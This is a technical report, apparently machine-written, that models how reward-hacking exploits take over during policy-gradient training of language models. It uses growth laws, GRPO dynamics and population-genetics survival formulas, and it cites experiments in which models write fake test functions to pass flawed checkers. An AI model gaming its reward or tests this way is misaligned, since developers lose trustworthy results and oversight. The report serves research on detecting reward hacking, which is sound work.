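# Population-dynamics and bandit models of how exploits take over in policy-gradient training

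## Reward hacking onset and the simplest model of it

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, is usually an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Reward hacking happens when the model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, and a behavior that does this is called an exploit. Many exploits start out in one response out of hundreds or thousands and end up in most responses. The mathematics used to describe this takeover comes partly from bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and partly from population genetics, which studies how a favored variant spreads.

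In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave two small Qwen3 models 992 LeetCode programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the model never sees that function. The model can write its own run_tests() that passes almost anything, and the flawed checker then runs the model's version. A response gets 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes either the genuine tests or the model's own. A response with a fake test function can therefore get 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution, and on a hard problem the fake is much easier to write.

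In training runs with flawed rewards, the exploit tends to stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes this pattern in a deliberately simple setting. The company trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a hidden reward bonus for using the word "silver" in short texts on unrelated topics. The word's frequency stayed near zero, then rose to about half of the responses within roughly 20 training steps. In a second set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and rarer words took longer to spread. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.56% of the stories before training, reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper", which started at 0.31%, took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was in 47.7% of the stories when the run ended at step 100.

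If the "Tuesday" run had ended much sooner, the model might have seemed never to learn the exploit. Some negative results are uncertain for the same reason, since a finite run cannot show whether the model would have learned the exploit with more training. For example, Golechha, Black and Bloom found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, did not take up the available exploits when they knew of them only from synthetic training documents. Both models did learn to hack in most runs where the prompt described the exploits.

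### Dating the takeover

The date of a takeover depends on the threshold used to define it, and research groups choose different ones. Deng and colleagues date onset to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against tests with three known holes, and by their rule onset came near step 164. The rate was still only about 40% around step 180, so the 50% rule would date onset later. Someone who wants an early warning might set the threshold far lower, say at 2% of episodes, and date onset earlier.

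Noise can push the measured rate over a low threshold. In a batch of 256 responses, "more than 2%" means six or more, and a model whose true rate is 1% will produce that many in about one batch out of 20. If the true rate stays at 1%, a false onset is likely within a few dozen steps. Requiring two consecutive evaluations above the threshold, or smoothing the curve first, makes this less likely.

The more slowly an exploit takes over, the more its onset date depends on the choice of threshold. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model against a language-model judge with a known, planted bias. They dated the onset in each run with 12 pairs of thresholds, one for the extra reward the bias produced and the other for how common the favored feature had become among high-scoring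 responses. In a run where the judge favored a certain output format, the dates ranged from step 301 to step 443. In a run where it favored self-praise, they ranged only from step 478 to step 492. The format run was also the only one of the six takeovers in which the exploit's frequency did not rise by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset.

The groups also count different events as hacks, so their hack rates can't be compared directly. Beigi and colleagues count a response as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts to rig the tests, and even correct solutions that come with a rigged test function.

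### From rollouts to an update

A rollout is one complete response that the model samples during training and the scorer scores. By default, Deng and colleagues use 16 prompts per training step and 16 rollouts per prompt, so the group size G is 16 and the batch size N is 256.

A language model turns internal scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If two options have scores 0 and −6.9, their exponentials are 1 and 0.001, so the second option has a probability of about 0.1%. With two options, the log-odds of one, z = ln(p/(1−p)), equal its score minus the other's. A probability of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9, 1% has −4.6, and 50% has 0.

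The log-odds scale makes growth during the quiet period easier to see. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is barely visible on an ordinary chart, but it covers 2.3 units of log-odds, the same as a rise from 50% to 91%.

The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses. A policy-gradient method changes the model's parameters θ after each rollout y by

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y)

where η is the learning rate, r the reward, b a baseline such as the average reward, and the last term the direction that makes y more likely. The difference r − b is the advantage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the case of two options governed by a single log-odds value z. The last term is then 1 − p for a rollout that uses the option with probability p, and −p for a rollout that uses the other.

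Suppose the exploit has p = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.1 and the baseline is 1.1. An exploit rollout with reward 3.5 pushes z up by 0.1 × 2.4 × 0.99, or about 0.24, before averaging over the batch. An ordinary rollout pushes z up by only 0.0006 if it fails and gets 0.5, and down by 0.0024 if it solves the problem. So while the exploit is rare, nearly all the change in z comes from the few rollouts that contain it. The baseline reduces the scatter of the updates without changing their average. Without it, the exploit rollout would push z up by 0.35 and each ordinary rollout would push it down slightly.

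GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from other rollouts of the same prompt and then divides by their spread:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 uses the exploit and gets a reward of 3.5, while the other 15 fail and get 0.5. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73, so the exploit's advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26. The size of the bonus doesn't affect these advantages, so the exploit would still get 3.87 if passing added 0.3 points instead of 3. If eight of the other 15 rollouts solve the problem honestly, the exploit and the honest solutions each get an advantage of 0.88. If all 16 rollouts fail with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step.

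In practice, GRPO also clips large changes in a response's probability. Rad and colleagues find that with small steps, clipping does not change the policy's average motion to leading order, so a simple model can leave it out.

These methods learn on-policy, meaning from rollouts that the current model has just produced. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of using the exploit, a batch of 256 contains 0.26 exploit rollouts on average, and about 77% of batches contain none. On those steps the exploit receives no reward, however high its reward would have been.

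### A bandit with one rare exploit

Rad and colleagues treat each prompt as a small bandit problem. Strictly, every possible response would be a separate option, or arm, but there are far too many to follow, so they group responses into recurring modes and give each mode its own probability and logit. The simplest version for reward hacking has two arms. One is the exploit, whose probability p starts at a small value p0. The other is ordinary behavior, which covers all other responses, good and bad.

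The reward gap Δ is the average reward of the exploit minus that of ordinary behavior. It depends on the prompt's difficulty as well as the flaw. For example, suppose ordinary code always compiles and the exploit always works. Under Deng and colleagues' scoring rule, if ordinary code solves the problem one time in five, it averages 1.1 points and Δ is 2.4. If it solves the problem nine times in ten, it averages 3.2 points and Δ is 0.3.

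The two-arm model holds Δ fixed and covers only one prompt. In real training, ordinary behavior improves along the way, and all prompts share the same parameters, which is why Deng and colleagues built a simulator that lets behavior spread between prompts. Grouping responses also hides how concentrated each group is, which in the equations of Rad and colleagues affects how fast the whole group gains or loses probability. If ordinary behavior is a single mode, an exploit with ten equally likely forms at first spreads at a little over half the speed of an exploit with one form.

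Three quantities describe the resulting curve. The delay, t50, is the number of training steps until half of the rollouts use the exploit, which matches what Deng and colleagues call onset. The width is the number of steps the exploit takes to go from 10% to 90% of rollouts. Abruptness is the delay divided by the width, so a long delay followed by a quick rise means high abruptness.

A useful baseline is an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts and gains 0.1 in log-odds per step. It passes 2% at step 30 and 50% at step 69, so an early-warning rule set at 2% and the half-of-rollouts rule give onsets 39 steps apart on the same smooth curve. It passes 10% at step 47 and 90% at step 91, for a width of 44 steps and an abruptness of 1.6. Doubling the speed halves both the delay and the width, leaving the abruptness unchanged. An abruptness far above 1.6 from the same starting point would therefore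 mean the log-odds climbed slowly at first and faster later.

Some runs have no width in this sense because their hack rate never reaches 90%. The hack rate that Beigi and colleagues recorded, for example, leveled off near 65%. For such runs, one has to measure the width from 10% to 90% of the plateau and state that it is relative to the plateau.

### Selection, drift and mutation

Population genetics uses selection, drift and mutation to describe how a rare type becomes common. Selection is the systematic increase of types that leave more offspring than average. In replicator dynamics, the standard equation for selection, a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. If a type makes up 1% of the population and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest, its share rises to about 1.1% in one generation. Drift is random change in a type's share, which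 the Wright–Fisher model represents by treating each generation as a random sample from the one before. In a population of 256, the share of a type at 1% typically moves by about 0.6 percentage points per generation through drift. Mutation introduces new types.

| Population genetics | Policy-gradient training | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A type's share of the population | A behavior's probability | Exact in the bandit; loose in a language model, where a behavior is a grouping of many responses |
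| Fitness minus average fitness | Advantage | Exact for one kind of small update; loose for the plain policy gradient and GRPO |
| Selection cannot create an absent type | Training cannot reinforce a behavior with zero probability | Exact in the bandit |
| One generation | One training step | Loose; the learning rate sets how much a step changes |
| Drift in a finite population | Sampling noise in a finite batch | Loose |
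| Mutation | A change in the exploit's probability caused by learning something else | Loose; the bandit has no such term |

The row on drift is the easiest to misread. Treating the batch size as a population size would greatly overstate how easily a rare exploit dies out. Rad and colleagues show that a finite number of rollouts adds noise of the Wright–Fisher form, which shrinks with the square root of the group size. But their noise is also proportional to the learning rate, which has no counterpart in a population. In the Wright–Fisher model the sample becomes the next generation, so a variant is lost if none of its carriers leaves offspring. A training batch changes the policy only slightly. When 256 rollouts contain no exploit, the exploit's probability barely moves, and it can still appear in the next batch.

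*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) derives Wright–Fisher dynamics for populations of whole models, in which trained models are copied and altered. The paper explicitly does not extend the result to gradient descent within a single training run, which is another reason for care in applying population models there. Nothing reproduces within a run, so the correspondence has to come from the update equation itself.

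Rad and colleagues consider an update that maximizes expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. In the limit of small steps, this update follows the replicator equation exactly, with advantage as fitness. But the plain softmax gradient, which GRPO also uses, has an extra factor that depends on a behavior's probability, and for an exploit that factor is smallest when the exploit is rarest.

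## How fast a rewarded behavior spreads under three update rules

The extra factor in the softmax gradient can lengthen the delay before an exploit spreads from tens of steps to thousands. To simplify, assume that batches are large enough for sampling noise to average out, that training doesn't penalize moving away from the starting model, and that the reward gap Δ stays fixed. The exploit's probability over training then depends only on its initial probability p0, the learning rate η, the reward gap and the update rule.

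Each growth law below takes two calculations. One gives the speed of the log-odds, dz/dt, where t counts training steps. The other converts that speed into a change in probability, using the slope of the softmax:

dp/dt = p(1−p) · dz/dt

The slope of p with respect to its log-odds is 0.25 when half of the rollouts use the exploit and about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. The same small change in log-odds therefore moves p about 250 times less in the second case.

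### Natural gradients and the replicator law

If ordinary behavior earns r on average, the policy as a whole earns r + pΔ, and the gradient of that average with respect to z is Δp(1−p). A natural gradient corrects for the flat slope of the softmax. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters change. With a single log-odds value, this amounts to dividing the gradient by p(1−p), which leaves

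dz/dt = ηΔ

dp/dt = ηΔ · p(1−p)

The lower line is the replicator equation for two types. The exploit's reward exceeds the policy's average by (1−p)Δ, and its share p grows at a relative rate of η(1−p)Δ.

Under this law the log-odds rise in a straight line and p follows a logistic curve, the familiar S-shape. The log-odds have to climb from z0 to zero, so

t50 = ln((1−p0)/p0) / (ηΔ)

Going from 10% to 90% requires a log-odds increase of 2 ln 9, or 4.39, so the width is 4.39/(ηΔ). The exploit that gained 0.1 in log-odds per step followed this law, with a delay of 69 steps and a width of 44 steps.

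Multiplicative weights, an online learning algorithm also called Hedge, gives the same result without calculus. At each step it multiplies every option's probability by exp(η × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(ηΔ), so z rises by exactly ηΔ, even when the steps are large.

In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), the economists Börgers and Sarin studied a version of the Bush–Mosteller model, in which rewards directly change a learner's choice probabilities. In a simple rule of this kind, choosing an option with reward r raises its probability by a fraction θr of the probability it does not yet have, and the other options shrink in proportion. Suppose the learner picks the exploit with probability p. Picking it raises p by θ(1−p) times the exploit's reward, and picking ordinary behavior lowers p by θp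 times the reward for ordinary behavior. The average change is again the replicator equation, θp(1−p)Δ, where Δ is the exploit's reward minus that of ordinary behavior. Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the continuous-time limit of their model is exactly the replicator process. When those conditions fail, a second effect called probability matching also appears.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, also derived the law for a natural policy gradient, using a two-armed bandit with one softmax parameter. Their selection term is the learning rate times p(1−p) times the difference in average reward. They compare it with Kimura's equation for gene frequencies, which has the same term. They also find a smaller term, which they call mutation, that pushes the policy away from both extremes. It comes from noisy updates acting on the curved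 softmax function. Because it is proportional to the square of the learning rate, it becomes negligible when the steps are small.

### The plain policy gradient

Most language-model training follows the ordinary gradient with respect to the logits, not the natural gradient. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows how one sampled response changes the logits under this rule. The sampled option's logit rises by η(1−P)A, where P is its probability and A its advantage. Every other option's logit falls by η times its own probability times A.

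In the two-arm model, a fraction p of the rollouts move z by η(1−p) times their advantage, and the rest move it by −ηp times theirs. If r_e and r_o are the average rewards of the exploit and of ordinary behavior, and b is the baseline, the average push is

dz/dt = η[p(1−p)(r_e − b) − (1−p)p(r_o − b)] = ηΔ · p(1−p)

The baseline cancels. Converting to probability brings in the softmax slope once more:

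dp/dt = ηΔ · [p(1−p)]²

If the exploit and ordinary behavior have separate logits, as in Li's equations, the two logits move in opposite directions and z changes twice as fast. This factor is the same at every p, so the effect is the same as doubling η.

Under the plain gradient, a single exploit rollout produces a large update to z, but these rollouts are so rare that the average update is tiny. At p = 0.001, the plain gradient moves z about a thousand times more slowly than the natural gradient does with the same η and Δ.

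The exact delay is

t50 = [1/p0 − 1/(1−p0) + 2 ln((1−p0)/p0)] / (ηΔ)

For a rare exploit the first term dominates, so the delay is close to 1/(ηΔp0). This is because dp/dt is about ηΔp² while p is small, so 1/p falls by about ηΔ on every step. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts has 1/p = 1,000, and it reaches half of them when 1/p = 2. If ηΔ is 0.1, that takes roughly 10,000 steps. Halfway through, after 5,000 steps, the exploit is still in only about 0.2% of rollouts.

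People often describe softmax policy gradients as replicator dynamics, and Rad and colleagues call their GRPO equation a "replicator-style" flow. Both equations favor the same behaviors, but a rare behavior spreads at very different speeds under the two. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the softmax gradient multiplies each option's advantage by the option's own probability before adding it to the logit, while multiplicative weights adds the advantage without that factor.

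Hennes and colleagues use the example of repeated matching pennies, in which the learner wins a round by choosing the same side as its opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then the learner rarely plays tails, so the plain gradient raises the logit for tails only slowly. Hedge adapts much faster. When they added a third action that always loses, the plain gradient's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. The learner sees the payoff of every action on every round, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the difference. Their proposed algorithm changes one line of the policy gradient so that the update bypasses the softmax slope.

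Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a model that mixes several fixed policies. They write that the plain gradient "does not quite recover" the replicator equation, while the natural gradient does. They also trained a small Gemma model that initially answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. When only Alice's answers could earn reward, the model came to answer almost always as Alice. However, a behavior that starts at 50% is already past the slow part of every curve discussed here, so the experiment can't distinguish between the laws.

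The proof in Barzdukas and colleagues implies that two exploits with equal rewards keep the same ratio to each other throughout training under replicator dynamics, but that the ratio grows in favor of the more common one under the plain gradient. If one exploit starts at 0.2% and another at 0.1%, their values of 1/p are 500 and 1,000, and both fall at the same speed. When the more common exploit reaches 1%, its 1/p has dropped by 400, so the other is at 1/600, or about 0.17%, and the ratio between them has grown from two to six. The rarer exploit would need about twice the reward gap to start spreading rapidly at the same time. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all behavior for GRPO, among modes that the scorer rewards equally. GRPO divides all the advantages in a group by the same number, which changes how quickly the modes grow or shrink but not which one wins.

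### GRPO when only the exploit earns reward

The third law comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that the exploit always earns Δ and everything else earns nothing, as on a problem too hard for the model to solve honestly. The standard deviation is then Δ√(p(1−p)), which is small when the exploit is rare. Dividing by it strengthens the push just when the plain gradient is weakest:

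dz/dt = ηΔ · p(1−p) / (Δ√(p(1−p))) = η√(p(1−p))

dp/dt = η · [p(1−p)]^(3/2)

Rad and colleagues derived this equation as the law of motion for GRPO with a perfect checker. In their version, p is the share of wrong solutions and it shrinks. For reward hacking the roles change places, because the flawed checker counts the exploit as a success. The equation has an exact solution, which gives

t50 = 2(1−2p0) / (η√(p0(1−p0)))

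or close to 2/(η√p0) for a rare exploit. Making the exploit 100 times rarer multiplies the delay by ten. Under the plain gradient it would multiply the delay by 100.

The reward gap does not appear in the formula because the size of the bonus does not affect GRPO's advantages here. Under the other two laws, doubling the gap halves the delay. The gap cancels only when the exploit is the sole source of differences in reward. If ordinary behavior also succeeds some of the time, the standard deviation no longer shrinks along with p, and the growth law changes. GRPO's growth law also assumes groups large enough to contain several exploits, because no advantage in a group of G rollouts can exceed √(G−1).

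Different models of GRPO can give different growth laws. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models GRPO with an equation in which each cluster of responses grows at a rate proportional to its success rate minus the overall success rate. This is a replicator equation multiplied by GRPO's normalization factor. If the exploit is the only success and the groups are very large, it becomes dp/dt = η√(p(1−p)), which has one fewer factor of p(1−p) than the equation of Rad and colleagues. An exploit starting at 0.1% would then have an abruptness of only 0.8. The factor is missing because the equation uses advantages directly as fitness, as a natural gradient would, instead of multiplying them by the slope of the softmax.

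### Delay, width and abruptness

The table compares the three laws for an exploit that starts in 0.1% of rollouts. Delays and widths are in units of 1/(ηΔ) steps for the first two laws and 1/η steps for GRPO.

| Law | dp/dt | Delay | Width | Abruptness | Part of the delay spent below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (natural gradient) | ηΔ · p(1−p) | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Plain gradient | ηΔ · [p(1−p)]² | 1,013 | 26.6 | 38 | 89% |
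| Square-root (GRPO, only the exploit rewarded) | η · [p(1−p)]^(3/2) | 63 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 69% |

The delays in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the same η produces steps of different sizes under different rules, and in practice developers tune the learning rate for each method. Abruptness can be compared across rules because it doesn't depend on the learning rate. If each learning rate is set so that the exploit takes 44 steps to go from 10% to 90%, the delay is 69 steps under the replicator law, 260 under the square-root law and 1,675 under the plain gradient.

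Under the replicator law, the exploit stays below 1% of rollouts for a third of the time it takes to reach half, so a moderately careful developer watching the hack rate would see it coming. Under the plain gradient, it stays below 1% for nearly nine-tenths of the time it takes to reach half. A developer who stopped such a run after 1,400 steps would find the exploit in well under 1% of rollouts, about 275 steps before it would have reached half.

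The three rules also differ in how much a behavior's initial rarity delays its spread. If its starting probability p0 falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the delay grows by a third under the replicator law, about threefold under the square-root law, and tenfold under the plain gradient.

All three curves are symmetric around 50%, so a law with a slow start also has a slow finish. When the rise from 10% to 90% takes 44 steps under each law, the rise from 90% to 99% takes 24 steps under the replicator law, 59 under the square-root law and 157 under the plain gradient. A hack rate that stays in the nineties for a hundred steps may therefore still be rising.

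### How normalization changes the objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, offer a compact way to see where the laws come from. They consider rewards that are either one or zero, and show that several popular algorithms all climb some increasing function h(p) of the probability of success. In the two-arm model, with the exploit as the only success, the log-odds then move at

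dz/dt = η · h′(p) · p(1−p)

where h′ is the slope of h. The plain policy gradient climbs p itself, so h′ is one and the full extra factor remains. GRPO climbs a function close to 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1−p)), and this cancels half of the factor. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds. Its slope is 1/(p(1−p)), which cancels the factor entirely and yields the replicator law. A one-word change in the normalization can thus move training from one law to another.

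All of these functions have their maximum at p = 1, and for a single prompt they lead to the same endpoint. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one over another. However, how long an exploit stays hidden depends more on the path training takes than on where it ends.

Another choice for h is the logarithm of p, which Davis and Recht associate with rejection sampling, where the model trains only on its successful responses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its training method, MaxRL, on the same idea. MaxRL divides each advantage by the average reward for the prompt, so successes on hard problems get more weight. In the paper's reported tests, MaxRL did better than GRPO, and sampling several answers per problem was up to 20 times more efficient.

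A method that learns faster from rare correct solutions should also learn faster from rare incorrect ones that pass a flawed checker. With h = ln p, the growth law is dp/dt = ηp(1−p)², which is almost the replicator law while the exploit is rare. Starting from 0.1%, the delay is 7.9/η, compared with 63/η for GRPO under the square-root law. With N rollouts per prompt, the boost over the plain gradient is at most a factor of N, so a very rare exploit would gain less than in this calculation.

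### Testing the laws on rare words

Prime Intellect's experiment with forest stories is a good test of the laws because it varied the initial frequency and kept most other things the same. Each run trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Prime Intellect tried six words. The most common, "whisper", appeared in 83.59% of stories before training, so it started above 50%. The other five were rare enough to have a delay before reaching 50%.

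The predictions in the next table were calculated for this report from the company's figures. Each law has one free constant, the number of steps per unit of time, chosen to minimize the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. The "Tuesday" run ended just short of 50%, so its 50% point is taken to be step 101.

| Word | Frequency before training | Observed steps to 50% | Replicator law | Plain gradient | Square-root law |
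|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 47 | 152 | 76 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 42 | 77 | 54 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 39 | 52 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 30 | 17 | 24 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 18 | 4 | 9 |

The square-root law fits best. Its predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the replicator law and 1.8 for the plain gradient. A straight line fitted to the five points on log-log axes gives a delay proportional to p0^(−0.55), close to the exponent of −0.5 that the square-root law predicts for rare behaviors.

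Prime Intellect interprets the same data differently. According to the company, above a frequency of about 1% the delay falls linearly with the logarithm of the frequency, by three to five steps per doubling, as the replicator law predicts. Only three words lie in this range, and one of them has no delay, but the ratio between the other two delays is closest to the replicator law's prediction. The delay for "midnight" was 1.6 times that for "forgotten", while the replicator law predicts a ratio of 1.7, the square-root law 2.5 and the plain gradient 4.3.

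In the company's table, doubling a word's frequency saves more steps when the word is rare. "Copper" is twice as frequent as "Tuesday" and took over 55 fewer steps. The company nevertheless says the relationship between frequency and steps flattens below 1%, because an early search phase takes up most of the time. A replicator law fitted only to "midnight" and "forgotten" predicts about 25 steps for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday", far fewer than they took. So replicator growth could explain the whole table only if something else slowed the rarest words down.

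Random sampling is one possible explanation. At a frequency of 0.16%, fewer than one in five batches of 128 would contain a "Tuesday" story, so the assumption of large batches fails at the start of that run. The groups within each batch are even smaller, which makes the square-root law less reliable for the same words.

The initial frequencies are also uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in only one of them, and its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The square-root law would match the "Tuesday" run exactly if the true frequency were about 0.09%, well within that range. Sampling error is a less plausible explanation for the replicator law's poor fit. With the speed fitted to the two more common words, a 45-step delay for "copper" would require an initial frequency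 near 0.004%. The chance of then finding two "copper" stories among 640 is less than one in a thousand.

Other features of the experiment make the match with GRPO less secure than the fit suggests:

- There are only five points, apparently from one run per word, so there is no way to know how much the delays would vary if someone repeated the runs.
- Prime Intellect describes the training signal as whether a rollout did better or worse than its group's average. This describes GRPO, but also similar methods that skip the division by the standard deviation. For those methods, theory predicts the plain-gradient law, which fits worst.
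- In the company's setup, the total reward is a weighted sum of the hidden bonus and a visible score for the task. The forest prompt had no formatting rules to satisfy, so the competition was probably weaker than in its other runs, but any variation in the visible score would still change the standard deviation.

"Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because the language model first had to shift to a different kind of story, a step that no two-arm model includes. Training it to use "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model was writing stories closer to adventures than fairy tales to fit the word in. "Copper" caused almost no such changes, since a copper key or copper-colored leaves fit easily into a forest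 story.

The company also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within groups in its experiments with the word "silver". In every run where the model learned the trick, this variance peaked within two steps of the takeoff, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is greatest when 50% of responses earn it. Under all three laws, p also rises fastest at 50%, so the finding does not help choose between them.

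The width of the rise, measured as the number of steps from 10% to 90%, would be a much better test than the delay, because the laws can give the same delay but different widths. Given the initial frequency and the delay of "copper", its rise should take about 34 steps under the replicator law, about 13 under the square-root law and about four under the plain gradient.

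## Waiting for the first exploit and its early survival

The three growth laws assume that every batch contains the exploit in proportion to its probability. This assumption fails when the exploit is very rare. If its probability is 0.01% and each training step samples 256 rollouts, about 39 batches out of 40 contain no exploit, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. The early part of the curve therefore depends on which batches happen to contain the exploit.

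Population geneticists have worked on a similar problem since the 1920s. A favorable mutation starts in a single individual, and whether it survives the next few generations depends mostly on chance. Some results carry over to policy-gradient training, but the best-known one, the formula for a new mutant's chance of survival, mostly does not.

### The wait for the first hit

Call a rollout that uses the exploit a hit. Each of the N rollouts in a batch misses with probability 1−p0, so the chance of at least one hit in a step is

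1 − (1−p0)^N

If p stays at p0 until the first exploit is sampled, each step has the same independent chance of sampling one, and the average wait in steps is one divided by that chance. With N = 256 and p0 = 0.0001, the chance is 2.5% per step and the average wait is about 40 steps. The median is 28 steps, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are about 2 and 118. Two runs with the same model, prompts and settings could therefore sample their first exploit a hundred steps apart.

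When N·p0 is small, the average wait is close to 1/(N·p0), so an exploit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to appear. The same arithmetic applies to searching for exploits before training. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, uses it to calculate how much real data a model needs to retain rare knowledge, and notes that a sample of 1/p items has only a 63% chance of containing an item with frequency p. A developer who reads 10,000 rollouts from the starting model would therefore have a 37% chance of missing an exploit with a frequency of 1 in 10,000.

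### The survival of a new mutation

A favorable mutation usually disappears soon after it arises. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, traces the mathematics to R. A. Fisher, who treated the carriers of a new mutation as a branching process. Each carrier independently leaves a random number of offspring with a mean of 1+s, where s is the mutation's selective advantage. If s is 0.1 and the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that the first carrier has no offspring and the mutation is lost after one generation is e^(−1.1), or about 33%.

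J. B. S. Haldane extended this in 1927 to the chance of ultimate survival. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all the founder's offspring die out, so the probability of loss, x, must satisfy

x = exp(−(1+s)(1−x))

Let π = 1−x be the probability of survival. If s and π are both small, expanding the exponential gives sπ ≈ π²/2, and so π ≈ 2s, which is Haldane's approximation. For s = 0.1 the approximation gives 20%, slightly above the exact solution of 17.6%. A mutation with a 10% advantage therefore dies out more than 80% of the time, even in a very large population.

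The factor of two comes from the Poisson distribution. In a doctoral thesis, Pennings considers a population where every individual has either no offspring or two, and a mutant with a 10% advantage survives 18% of the time. If individuals have either none or four, with the same average, the mutant survives 6% of the time. The general rule is 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues prove it for a broad class of populations under moderately strong selection in *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2021).

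Haldane's formula covers a mutation with one carrier. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance of fixation, meaning that a type takes over the whole population, from any starting frequency p. If M(x) is the average change per generation at frequency x and V(x) is its variance, then

u(p) = ∫₀ᵖ G(x) dx / ∫₀¹ G(x) dx, with G(x) = exp(−∫ 2M/V dx)

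Suppose each individual carries one copy of the gene, as in bacteria. Selection then gives M = s·x(1−x), the replicator equation again, and random sampling gives V = x(1−x)/N. The factor x(1−x) cancels, leaving

u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A single copy has p = 1/N, and in a large population the formula gives Haldane's value of 2s. With no advantage, the chance of fixation is p. Kimura's example has a 4 in place of each 2 because its organisms carry two copies of each gene.

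### Establishment and the length of a sweep

In Kimura's formula, the starting frequency matters only through Np, the number of copies, and fixation is almost certain once Np is well above 1/s. In *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, Desai and Fisher call it establishment when a surviving lineage becomes large enough to grow predictably, and they show that this happens at around 1/s copies. Lineages mostly drift below that size and grow at rate s above it.

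The survival probability also determines the waiting time for a successful mutation. If each individual mutates with probability U per generation, a population of N produces N·U mutants per generation. Under Haldane's formula, each survives with probability 2s, so a mutant that will survive appears on average every 1/(2NUs) generations. In Desai and Fisher's model the wait is twice as long, because offspring numbers have a variance of two, which lowers the survival probability to s.

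A sweep is the spread of a favored variant through the population. Under the replicator law, the variant's log-odds rise by s per generation, so going from one copy to all but one takes 2 ln(N−1)/s generations, or about (2/s) ln N. *A coalescent model for the effect of advantageous mutations on the genealogy* cites the same result for organisms with two copies of each gene, with 2N in place of N. But *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) finds that when selection is weak, this deterministic calculation gives very different durations from a random simulation.

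The difference arises because mutations that survive tend to be the ones that multiplied unusually fast while they were rare. Desai and Fisher show that a surviving lineage later has, on average, the size it would have reached by growing smoothly from 1/s copies. It therefore takes about ln(Ns)/s generations, instead of ln(N)/s, to reach a large share of the population. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) describes this effect as an initial jump that takes little time compared with the rest of the sweep.

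In a population of 10,000, a single mutant with a 10% advantage has a frequency of 0.01%, the same as the exploit with p0 = 0.0001.

- Its lineage survives with a probability of about 18%.
- Establishment comes at around 10 copies. Kimura's formula gives an 86% chance of fixation from 10 copies and 99.8% from 30.
- If a mutant of this kind arises once every 100 generations, one that survives arrives about every 570 generations.
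- A surviving lineage needs about 69 generations to reach a large share of the population and about twice that for complete fixation. The simple formula, (2/s) ln N, gives 184 generations for the whole sweep.

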